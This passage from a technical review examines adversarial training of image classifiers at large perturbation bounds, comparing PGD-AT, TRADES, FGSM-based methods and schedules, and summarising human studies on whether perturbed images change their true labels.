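Liu and colleagues measured the gradients during training. They tested bounds up to 0.4 on MNIST but only up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so their CIFAR-10 results show how training changes as the bound grows but not what happens at 16/255.

During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, gradients were smaller at larger bounds. The weights moved away from their starting point more slowly, and the error on attacked training images stayed high for longer. This is roughly what we would expect if deep networks resemble linear ones, for which a constant classifier is optimal when the bound is large enough. The usual random initial weights are close to zero, so a network starts out close to a constant classifier, with output that depends little on the image.

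A narrow network can get permanently stuck giving the same answer for every image. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every training image is "dead", and adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation affects them. If every unit in a layer dies, later layers receive no information about the image and earlier layers receive no gradient, so the network stays stuck. This may have happened to Sharma and Chen's MNIST networks, but they did not investigate the cause.

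Later in training the difficulty is that the worst-case image depends on the weights. Suppose $x_1$ is the worst-case version of a photograph for the weights $\theta_1$, and $x_2$ is the worst-case version for slightly different weights $\theta_2$. Both lie within ε of the photograph, so they can be up to 2ε apart, however close $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are. The gradient can therefore change for two reasons: the weights have moved, and the attack has switched to a different image. Liu and colleagues give each reason a term in their bound on the change:

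$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_\varepsilon$ is the worst-case loss. $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights for a fixed image, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it changes with the image for fixed weights. The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second does not. Optimisation depends on the gradient staying similar over a small step, which becomes less certain as ε grows.

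The one-weight example from the theory section, with loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$ and $x=1$, gives the exact size of the jump. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss is $x/2$ and the worst-case $x$ switches from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The slope therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε = 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε = 1.2. The jump equals ε, which matches the 2ε term because the slope changes by half as much as $x$ does.

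Liu and colleagues also prove that, without an attack and for a smooth loss, the gradients shrink to zero as training continues. With an attack, they show only that gradients larger than $\gamma\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ become rare as γ grows. (They put the probability of such a gradient at no more than $4/(\gamma^2-2\gamma+4)$, but this contains an algebraic slip, and their proof gives $4/(\gamma-2)^2$.) Because this result is only an upper limit, it allows for large gradients at large perturbation bounds but doesn't prove that they occur.

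In the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training. In adversarial training, it was larger at larger perturbation bounds, and the weights were still fluctuating when training ended. The loss also curved more sharply around the final weights at larger bounds, as measured by the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

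To test whether the jumps in worst-case images were related to this curvature, Liu and colleagues moved the final weights a short distance in two opposite directions and attacked both versions of the network. When they moved the weights along a random line, the two attacks found nearly the same perturbations, and robust error did not change. When they moved them along the line of greatest curvature, the perturbations were much less alike and robust error rose sharply. The jumps and the curvature occur together, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't establish that one causes the other.

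### Raising the bound on a schedule

If large bounds are hardest to handle at the start, training can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues let the bound grow from zero over a period of $D$ epochs, either linearly or along a cosine curve, and hold it once it reaches its target. At epoch $d$ the linear version is

$$\varepsilon(d) = \min\left(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D}\right).$$

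On CIFAR-10 the target was 8/255 and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ was 16/255, so the bound reached its target halfway through the period.

The full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, repeats this over 200 epochs, divided into periods of 100, 50 and 50. It resets both the bound and the learning rate at the start of each period and saves a copy of the network at the end. The three copies then make predictions together. Using three copies adds no computation to training, but each prediction requires running all three.

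The table compares a constant bound with the linear schedule. Robust accuracy is the lowest average accuracy under any of five attacks, including versions of PGD and the random-search attack Square.

| Network and bound | Clean, constant | Clean, linear | Robust, constant | Robust, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 0.4 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | 71.8% | 76.4% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
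| The same, three periods | 71.7% | 78.1% | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | 81.4% | 81.5% | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| The same, three periods | 79.0% | 79.7% | 49.0% | 49.3% |

The schedule improves almost every result slightly, and it improves the VGG network's clean accuracy considerably. But on ResNet-18, most of the gain in robustness came from resetting the learning rate and combining three copies. With a constant bound, these two changes raised robust accuracy from 42.7% to 49.0%, and adding the schedule raised it by only another 0.3 points.

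A clearer benefit is more reliable training. On MNIST at 0.4, the schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant bound did. They also worked for very narrow networks that failed to train with a constant bound. Raising the learning rate gradually instead of the bound was less effective, and some of those runs failed at higher rates.

The first row of the table also contradicts the conclusion of Shaeiri and colleagues that a network can't learn at 0.4 from random weights. This LeNet did so at a constant bound, reaching a robust accuracy of 91.4% under the PGD attack used in training. Liu and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate that Shaeiri and colleagues tried. The networks and PGD settings also differed, so the learning rate may not fully explain the result. A robust starting point is evidently one of several ways to avoid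 the stall. The LeNet's accuracy fell to 80.4% under the Square attack, so the 90% that extended training achieved under PGD may also overstate robustness.

### When the loss falls but robustness disappears

Training can also fail while the loss looks normal. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs, so it needs far less computation than PGD. But networks trained against FGSM are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which their accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero within an epoch or so, while their accuracy under FGSM stays high and can exceed their clean accuracy.

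Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse every 100 batches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain FGSM training collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 in all three runs. Between one checkpoint and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. The training attack had stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so even that attack would have missed the problem.

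Like Shaeiri and colleagues, Pan also measured the loss along a straight line between two sets of weights. One set was a running average, which was still robust, and the other came from the collapsed network. Along the line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD lost between 69% and 77% of its value. Because the loss barely changes between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, minimising it does not move the network back to the robust weights.

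*SORA* attributes the problem to the fixed length of the FGSM step. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 still had high accuracy against steps of 6/255, but much lower accuracy at 2/255. It had learned to resist perturbations of about the length used in training and had become vulnerable to some shorter ones. According to *SORA*, this happens when the step is fixed and relatively large, which suggests that larger bounds make it worse. The false robustness of the MNIST network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained against FGSM at 0.4 fits this account. PGD with too few steps can cause similar trouble at a large enough bound, as it did in their network trained at 0.5.

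Several remedies try to keep the one-step attack effective:

- GradAlign, a method from 2020, penalises the network when the gradient of its loss points in different directions at different places within the bound.
- N-FGSM, from 2022, adds stronger random noise before the step and does not force the result back within the bound.
- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) targets "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss goes down when the attack tries to raise it. A few of these appear before the collapse, and the method penalises the network for them.
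- *SORA* draws the step size at random and uses shorter steps when the gradients before and after the step disagree. In one run of plain FGSM training, this disagreement began about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly fell.
- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one based on an $l^p$ norm. When the same recipe used the ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed.

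Pan instead lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. The method checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch, and if this has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, it resets the weights to their running average. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with this safeguard, while half of the runs without it did. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%. The safeguard also needs a training method whose average weights stay robust, so it doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

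The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of gradient attacks and Square:

| Training method | Steps per attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | One | 37.3% |
| N-FGSM | One | 47.8% |
| GradAlign | One | 48.0% |
| $l^p$ step (2025) | One | 49.6% |
| LIET (2025) | One | 50.0% |
| Method with weight resets (2026) | One | 50.5% |
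| PGD-AT | Several | 44.3% |
| PGD-AT with averaged weights | Several | 50.5% |

Plain FGSM gets 37.3% rather than near zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which comes from before the collapse. The best one-step methods now match PGD-AT with averaged weights, and Pan's method takes about half as long to train as PGD-AT. So at 8/255, a careful one-step attack is good enough for training. These experiments don't test whether this holds at 16/255, where a single step has to cover twice the distance.

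### What a better starting point can and cannot explain

Extended training succeeded at bounds where ordinary training failed, which proves that weights with a low worst-case loss exist at those bounds. On MNIST at 0.4, the same network later fitted the same images, so neither its size nor overlap between the classes can explain the stall. The closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes already conflicts at 0.37, but such conflicts were evidently too rare to matter much.

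Poor optimisation explains the complete failures at larger bounds better than it explains the partial failure on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The stall that Shaeiri and colleagues observed begins at roughly this bound, but training there doesn't always stall. The networks trained at 16/255 in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* still classified 60.2% of clean test images correctly, which a network stuck near its random starting weights could not do.

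Even with the better starting point, clean accuracy still fell from 87% to 75% at 16/255 and to 33% at 32/255. Five epochs without data augmentation may have been too few, and longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy. But the drop might also remain after perfect optimisation, either because the attack makes many weak features unusable or because the network has to learn to classify frogs perturbed to look like deer as frogs.

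At 16/255, the extended network's predictions differed from the original labels on 68% of the attacked images. A person might also have given some of those images a different label, so robust accuracy can't settle the matter.

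## Training experiments: what standard defences achieve at 16/255

Training from random weights at 16/255 can produce a working CIFAR-10 classifier, but how well it works depends on the training method. In 2022 Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of three standard methods, once at 8/255 and once at 16/255. (AWP here means TRADES with AWP added.) They attacked the six networks with Square and with GAMA-PGD, a 100-step gradient attack that was among the strongest known at the time. The figures are the percentages of test images that each network classified correctly:

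| Method | Training bound | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 50.06 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.85 | 15.92 | 24.16 |

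Raising the PGD-AT training bound to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and raised accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 by 11 points. Most of the loss in clean accuracy came above 10/255. A network trained at 10/255 had 79.38% clean accuracy and 18.18% robust accuracy at 16/255, a gain of 2.4 points in robust accuracy for a loss of 1.7 points in clean accuracy. Going from 10/255 to 16/255 added another 8.6 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points.

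TRADES does worse on every measure when trained at 16/255 than at 8/255, and is only about half as robust at the larger bound. AWP reduces the loss of robustness but doesn't prevent it. The method that Addepalli and colleagues propose had a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three runs. If the baselines vary about as little, these differences are too large to be noise from random initial weights.

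### What label conflict explains

Addepalli and colleagues favour label conflict as the explanation, meaning that the model is trained to answer "frog" even when the attack has made the frog look partly like a deer.

This fits PGD-AT well. The network loses clean accuracy but learns to keep classifying the image as "frog" under attack, which robust accuracy counts as correct. If label conflict were the only problem, a network trained at 16/255 should do worse on clean images but better under attack at 16/255.

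TRADES imposes nearly the same requirement, yet its network loses clean accuracy without becoming more robust. Test perturbations that change an image's true label can't explain this either. In tests at 8/255, where Addepalli and colleagues consider the perturbations imperceptible, raising the training bound lowers TRADES's accuracy by 14 points and PGD-AT's by only 2. Under the Square attack, which tends to leave the object recognisable even at 16/255, TRADES loses 9 points and PGD-AT gains 6.

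### Why TRADES loses robustness

One possible cause is that TRADES trains against a weaker attack than PGD-AT does. PGD-AT's attack lowers the probability of the correct class. TRADES's attack maximises the KL divergence from the clean prediction, which is equivalent to maximising the cross-entropy with the clean prediction as the label. If the network assigns 99% probability to "frog" on the clean image, the two attacks have almost the same objective. If it assigns 40% to "frog" and 30% to "deer", the TRADES attack can also increase its objective by making "deer" less likely, which doesn't help to cause a mistake. Networks trained at larger bounds are probably less confident, so the TRADES attack may be weaker at those bounds, where training needs a strong attack.

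Several other runs by Addepalli and colleagues bear on this. All of them used the same kind of network and trained at bounds of up to 16/255:

| Training | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT from random weights | 64.93 | 26.73 |
| PGD-AT from an already robust network | 72.04 | 23.01 |
| AWP from random weights | 71.63 | 15.92 |
| AWP from an already robust network | 75.28 | 22.61 |
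| AWP variant with a cross-entropy attack | 71.64 | 25.91 |
| The same variant, with a gradually rising bound | 77.16 | 24.93 |

The AWP variant is the paper's own method without its special treatment of oracle-invariant and oracle-sensitive images. It keeps the KL penalty but finds the perturbed images with a cross-entropy attack, as PGD-AT does. Its clean accuracy matches that of ordinary AWP, and its robust accuracy is 10 points higher.

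That is what one would expect if the weak attack were to blame, but the variant differs from the ordinary AWP run in two other ways. It doubles the size of the image perturbation when it computes the weight perturbation, and it uses the weights from the last epoch, whereas the ordinary run stopped early based on validation accuracy. In another experiment, Addepalli and colleagues put the KL divergence back into their full method, and robust accuracy at 16/255 fell by only 1.6 points. They present this as evidence that the KL attack is weaker, although they label the run as a change to the weight-perturbation step. On SVHN the KL attack gave better results, so they used it there.

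Under a one-step attack with a random start at 16/255, accuracy falls from 47.92% for the TRADES network trained at 8/255 to 36.99% for the one trained at 16/255. This drop is evidence that the second network did not merely learn to resist a weak attack. If it had, it should still do well against other weak attacks, as networks do after catastrophic overfitting.

The TRADES loss could also cause trouble when the attack is perfect. Consider again two equally likely images from different classes that are less than ε apart, so that an attacker can turn either into the other. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class of each image a probability of $\tfrac12+a$. After the attack the probability is $\tfrac12-a$, and the PGD-AT loss is $-\log(\tfrac12-a)$. For $a \ge 0$ this is lowest at $a=0$, where the classifier ignores the image and has a robust accuracy of 50%. The TRADES loss is

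$$-\log\left(\tfrac12+a\right)+2a\beta\,\log\frac{\tfrac12+a}{\tfrac12-a}.$$

When $a$ is small, the first term falls by about $2a$ and the penalty grows by only about $8\beta a^2$. A small enough positive $a$ therefore gives a lower total loss than $a = 0$, however large β is. At β = 5 the best $a$ is about 0.024, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 52%. The classifier labels both clean images correctly, but the attack flips both predictions, so robust accuracy is zero.

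In this example, the TRADES loss is lower for a low-confidence classifier with no robustness than for a constant one that is right half the time. The CIFAR-10 results at 16/255 differ in the same direction, with the TRADES network scoring 10 points higher than the PGD-AT network on clean accuracy and 17 points lower on robust accuracy. Low-confidence predictions may explain this difference, but that is an inference from two images. Measuring the TRADES network's confidence on clean photographs would be a simple way to test it.

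Robustness at 16/255 is still possible with this loss and attack. Addepalli and colleagues took an AWP network trained at a smaller bound and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255, following the extended training of Shaeiri and colleagues. The resulting network beat AWP from random weights on both measures. It also matched the clean accuracy of the TRADES network in the first table, with more than twice the robust accuracy. This suggests that much of the damage happens during long training at the full bound from random weights. Five epochs may be too few for the loss to do the same harm.

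### Does training from random weights stall?

The PGD-AT network in the first table started from random weights and reached 64.93% clean accuracy when trained at 16/255. Shaeiri and colleagues saw adversarial training from random weights stall at roughly this bound.

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold after 50 epochs and again after 100. Addepalli and colleagues trained a shallower ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best against seven-step PGD on validation images. Neither paper changes these settings one at a time at 16/255, so we can't tell which of them explains the difference in results.

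The results may also conflict less than they seem to. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or 2.30. One that typically gives the correct class of an attacked image a probability of 0.15 has a loss of about 1.90. The difference would look like very little progress on a plot of the training loss, but the second network could still classify a quarter of the attacked images correctly and do much better on clean ones.

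The second table also compares a robust starting point with random weights at the same final bound, a comparison missing from the original CIFAR-10 experiment. For PGD-AT, the robust start raised clean accuracy by 7 points but lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by nearly 4, whereas with AWP it improved both. Shaeiri and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy, 32%, for their own extended network, but they used a larger network and attacked it with plain PGD.

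Increasing the bound gradually has a similar benefit. In the run shown in the last row of the table, the bound stayed at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rose steadily, reaching 16/255 only in the final epoch. Compared with a fixed bound of 16/255, this raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered robustness by one point. Both runs required the network to keep its original prediction on every perturbed image, so at least part of the usual drop in clean accuracy can be avoided without changing any labels. But the bound in the gradual run was above 12/255 only in the last quarter of training, so the network was trained on fewer images that had gained features of another class, such as frogs with antlers. The gain could come from easier optimisation, less label conflict, or both.

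### Larger images

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the same bound may affect larger images differently. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained at a bound of 16/255 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used only adversarial images, each generated with 30 steps of PGD. Training a ResNet-101 took 38 hours on 128 GPUs.

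Under a ten-step attack at the same bound, that network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly and a deeper ResNet-152 classified 52.5%. The best earlier result was 27.9%. Xie and colleagues then raised the ResNet-152's accuracy to 55.7% by adding four blocks that smooth the network's internal features, averaging each location with others that resemble it.

These figures are about twice as high as PGD-AT's 26.73% on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. The type of attack probably explains most of the difference. Xie and colleagues used targeted attacks, which push the image towards one wrong class picked at random, whereas the attacks on CIFAR-10 could push towards whichever wrong class was easiest to reach. About 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can turn one breed into a similar one. A random target is another dog only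 about 12% of the time, so a targeted attack usually has to make a dog look like something unrelated, such as a space heater.

Random targets also avoid much of the label conflict. Xie and colleagues used them in both training and testing, so the network rarely had to label an image as a terrier after the attack had made it look like a similar breed. Their results show that training at this bound can work on large photographs, but provide little evidence about the harder problem of unrestricted attacks.

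The ten-step test was weak even for a targeted attack. Each step changed a colour value by at most 1.6, so ten steps could move it by at most 16, but the permitted range is 32 wide. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of steps to 2,000, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 42.6%.

Imagenette is a fairer comparison with CIFAR-10. It has ten ImageNet classes, here at 160 by 160 pixels, and Addepalli and colleagues tested an AWP-trained ResNet-18 on it with the unrestricted GAMA-PGD attack. The network reached 82.73% clean accuracy and 29.14% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 80.47% and 19.66% for the CIFAR-10 network trained with AWP at 8/255. Higher resolution may help, but the classes also differ, and some may be easier to tell apart.

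### Larger networks and recent results

A larger network also helps. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues compared their method with a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP. In 2022 this was the leading earlier entry without extra training data on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Its accuracy was 85.36% on clean images and, under AutoAttack, 56.17% at 8/255 and 23.11% at 16/255. It was still less robust at 16/255 than the much smaller PGD-AT network trained at that bound, though its clean accuracy was 20 points higher.

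These figures are historical, and the best scores at 8/255 have risen since. The newer scores are less informative about 16/255, because RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 defences against L-inf attacks only at 8/255 and doesn't require new entries to include results at larger bounds.

For large pretrained models, even 8/255 is a difficult bound. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, worked with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short written descriptions of the classes. They fine-tuned it on attacked images from one dataset and tested it on 16, so for 15 of these it had no training on the dataset itself. TeCoA is an existing fine-tuning method. The newer method of Fu and colleagues also trains the model to imitate the predictions of a second, unmodified CLIP model on the attacked images. They used the same bound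 for fine-tuning and testing:

| Bound | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, under PGD | New method, clean | New method, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46.99% | 26.96% | 57.75% | 35.16% |
| 4/255 | 36.86% | 7.89% | 55.99% | 17.76% |
| 8/255 | 30.14% | 1.35% | 51.15% | 5.73% |

TeCoA loses both clean and robust accuracy as the bound rises, much as TRADES does on CIFAR-10 at twice the bound. The new method keeps most of its clean accuracy but little of its robustness. On CIFAR-10 alone, its robust accuracy was 11.51% at 8/255, while a ResNet-18 trained directly on that dataset reaches about 50% under a stronger attack. The PGD figures are probably too high because the attack used only ten steps. At 1/255, two stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack reduced the new method's average robust accuracy from 35.16% to 11.43%.

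## Human labelling studies: when a perturbation changes what people see

Label conflict requires that some images within the perturbation bound look to a person like another class, and that the training attack finds them. Several research teams have shown people perturbed images and asked what they see.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can fail on a perturbed image $x^*$. In both cases, the network classifies the original image $x$ correctly, and $x^*$ lies within ε of $x$.

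- In a **sensitivity-based** example, the network changes its answer although the true label is the same. The formal definition asks only that $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ and takes it for granted that no perturbation within the bound changes the label.
- In an **invariance-based** example, the true label changes but the network's answer doesn't: $f(x^*) = f(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$. The new image must be a recognisable member of another class, so an image that nobody can label doesn't qualify.

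PGD-AT trains a network to avoid the first kind of mistake, but it also trains the network to make the second kind if the attack produces an image in $OS(x)$.

### Digits that people read differently

To find out how common invariance-based examples are, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without using any network. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits from other classes to find a close match. It then moved the test digit's pixel values as far towards the match as the L-inf bound allowed. They used bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 77/255 and 102/255.

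One of the researchers also made a set by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound to change 50 random test digits until each looked like a different digit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

| Bound | Made by | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
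| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. At a perturbation bound of 0.4, a person editing the images by hand could change the label of most digits, while the program changed the label of little more than a third. A search may therefore find few label-changing images because it is a poor search, even when many such images exist.

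The program did better under the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes. It changed the human label of 55 out of 100 digits, and the successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The next table compares four networks on the L-inf images. The first two columns give robust accuracy under PGD, scored against the original labels. The next two give the share of successfully altered digits for which the network's label matched the human label.

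| Network | PGD, 0.3 | PGD, 0.4 | Agrees with people, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS (2019 defence) | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD-AT at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS (2019 defence) | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

Only about 20 to 40 of the program's images passed the test at each bound, so these percentages are rough. But the undefended network, which PGD defeats completely, clearly matches human labels most often. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at a bound of 0.4 by the usual measure, but it misclassifies 92% of the digits whose true label changed.

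Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with PGD-AT at bounds from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger bounds agreed with people less often. Even training at 0.2 reduced agreement on digits altered by 0.3 or more, although it gave the network only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3. A network can thus become too insensitive to changes in the image at bounds where it has gained almost no protection.

Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits as well made high robust accuracy at large bounds harder to reach, as the theoretical model predicts. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often than defended networks trained without rotations and shifts, but still less often than an undefended network.

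### How a certificate can guarantee a wrong answer

Some defences come with a mathematical proof instead of an attack test. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation bound of 0.4. For 87% of test digits, the proof shows that no perturbation within the bound can change the network's correct answer, so no future attack can lower this figure.

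Tramèr and colleagues tested this network on their altered digits. On the 100 made by the program at 0.4, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Both rates of agreement with people are almost exactly the share of digits whose human label had not changed, so the network was right on the digits where the alteration had failed and wrong on nearly all the others.

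The proof correctly shows that the network's output is the same for every image in $S(x)$, but it contains no information about what those images look like. If the original is a 3 and someone finds a clear 5 within the bound, the certificate guarantees that the network will classify the 5 as a 3.

The same doubt applies to the MNIST network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained in two stages, which had 90% robust accuracy at a bound of 0.4. If a person can turn most digits into other digits within that bound, a network that kept its original answer for 90% of digits would misclassify many of the altered ones.

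These bounds are five to six times as large as 16/255, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The experiment shows that a popular benchmark allowed perturbations large enough to change labels, but it doesn't show how large a perturbation must be to do so on CIFAR-10.

### CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at the customary L-inf bound of 8/255 against their best network, a very large one trained mainly on synthetic images. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 at their own pace, first in attacked and then in clean form, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or higher. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

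On average, the three people labelled 64% of the attacked images correctly, while GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The human average was 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

To decide which images had lost their original label, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one person gave it with higher confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid, which is 7.3% of the test set. They describe two types:

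- **Deceptive** images, 39% of the 727, led most of the people to the same wrong class as the network. A horse, for example, had come to look like a dog.
- **Ambiguous** images no longer showed any clear object.

Of the 727 invalid images, only the deceptive ones, about 280 or 2.8% of the test set, seem to have moved into another class. Most of the others belong in what Tramèr and colleagues call the garbage class. The network changed its answer on the deceptive images along with the people, so these are not invariance-based examples either. The benchmark counts the network's new answer as an error, although most of the people gave the same one. Excluding all the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

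Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would get 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images right. This assumes a perfect score on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, which nobody labelled:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%,$$

where 1,675 is the average number that the three people got right out of 2,629. People make some mistakes even on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the true figure is probably lower. The unlabelled images are also where invariance-based examples would be, since the network kept the original answer on all of them. And because the attack aimed at the network, the estimate doesn't show how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

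The attack caused only part of the remaining 9.5% error. The labellers also misread some of the clean versions, and the drop from clean to attacked images is roughly 6% of the test set. About a third of the estimated human error would therefore have occurred without the attack. This weakens the paper's claim that invalid images explain the whole gap, and makes it less impressive that its forecasts of network accuracy level off near the same 90%.

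The panel had only three labellers, all from the team that ran the study. They knew the dataset and knew that an attack had altered the images. The validity rule is lenient, because one confident correct answer outweighs two wrong ones. Including GPT-4 could only reduce the number of invalid images, since its vote could count towards an image's validity but never against it. However, the rule makes no allowance for photographs that were unreadable before the attack. The figure of 727 could therefore be too high or too low, and settling this would take a larger independent panel.

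Even so, the result contradicts the common assumption, which Addepalli and colleagues share, that labels never change at 8/255. That assumption seems to hold for most photographs but not all.

Part of the confusion comes from treating a visible change as a change of object. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and perturbed pictures and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. A survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a bird photograph at 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image. Neither study asked participants whether the object had changed. A faint change that follows the right edges can alter what a tiny picture seems to show, while strong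 random speckle may leave the object easy to recognise.

### Why the attacked network matters

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether perturbations made with robust networks affect people more than those made with ordinary networks. They took photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, frogs and crabs, and perturbed the same photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with three adversarially trained ones. In total, 119 people recruited online viewed the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose one of the nine groups for each picture.

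The perturbations were limited in L2 norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and the largest limit in the main comparison was 30. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in L2 distance.

At a budget of 30, perturbations from a robust network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the robust network was used to target a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class up to the same budget had no effect. The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the robust network's effect, which was largely the same for times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds.

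This supports the claim of Addepalli and colleagues that an attack on a robust network changes features that people use. The effect did not always increase with the network's robustness, though. Perturbations made with the network trained at an L2 bound of 3 disrupted people's answers most, and those made with one trained at 10 disrupted them less at the same budget.

Each picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing every one by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 24. Every perturbation allowed under an L-inf bound of 16/255 therefore fits within the L2 budget of 30. But an L2 attacker can also leave the background alone and concentrate the whole perturbation on the animal's head, changing some values by far more than 16/255, so the 90% figure can't be carried over to L-inf at 16/255. Gaziv and colleagues tried L-inf perturbations and judged by eye that the effects were comparable, but they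 report no human responses to them.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used ordinary networks to perturb images of 256 by 256 pixels, with L-inf bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like one with no time limit. At a bound of 2/255, they chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Another neural network did so 85% of the time. The bias in people's choices was reliable across nearly 400 participants and grew with the bound.

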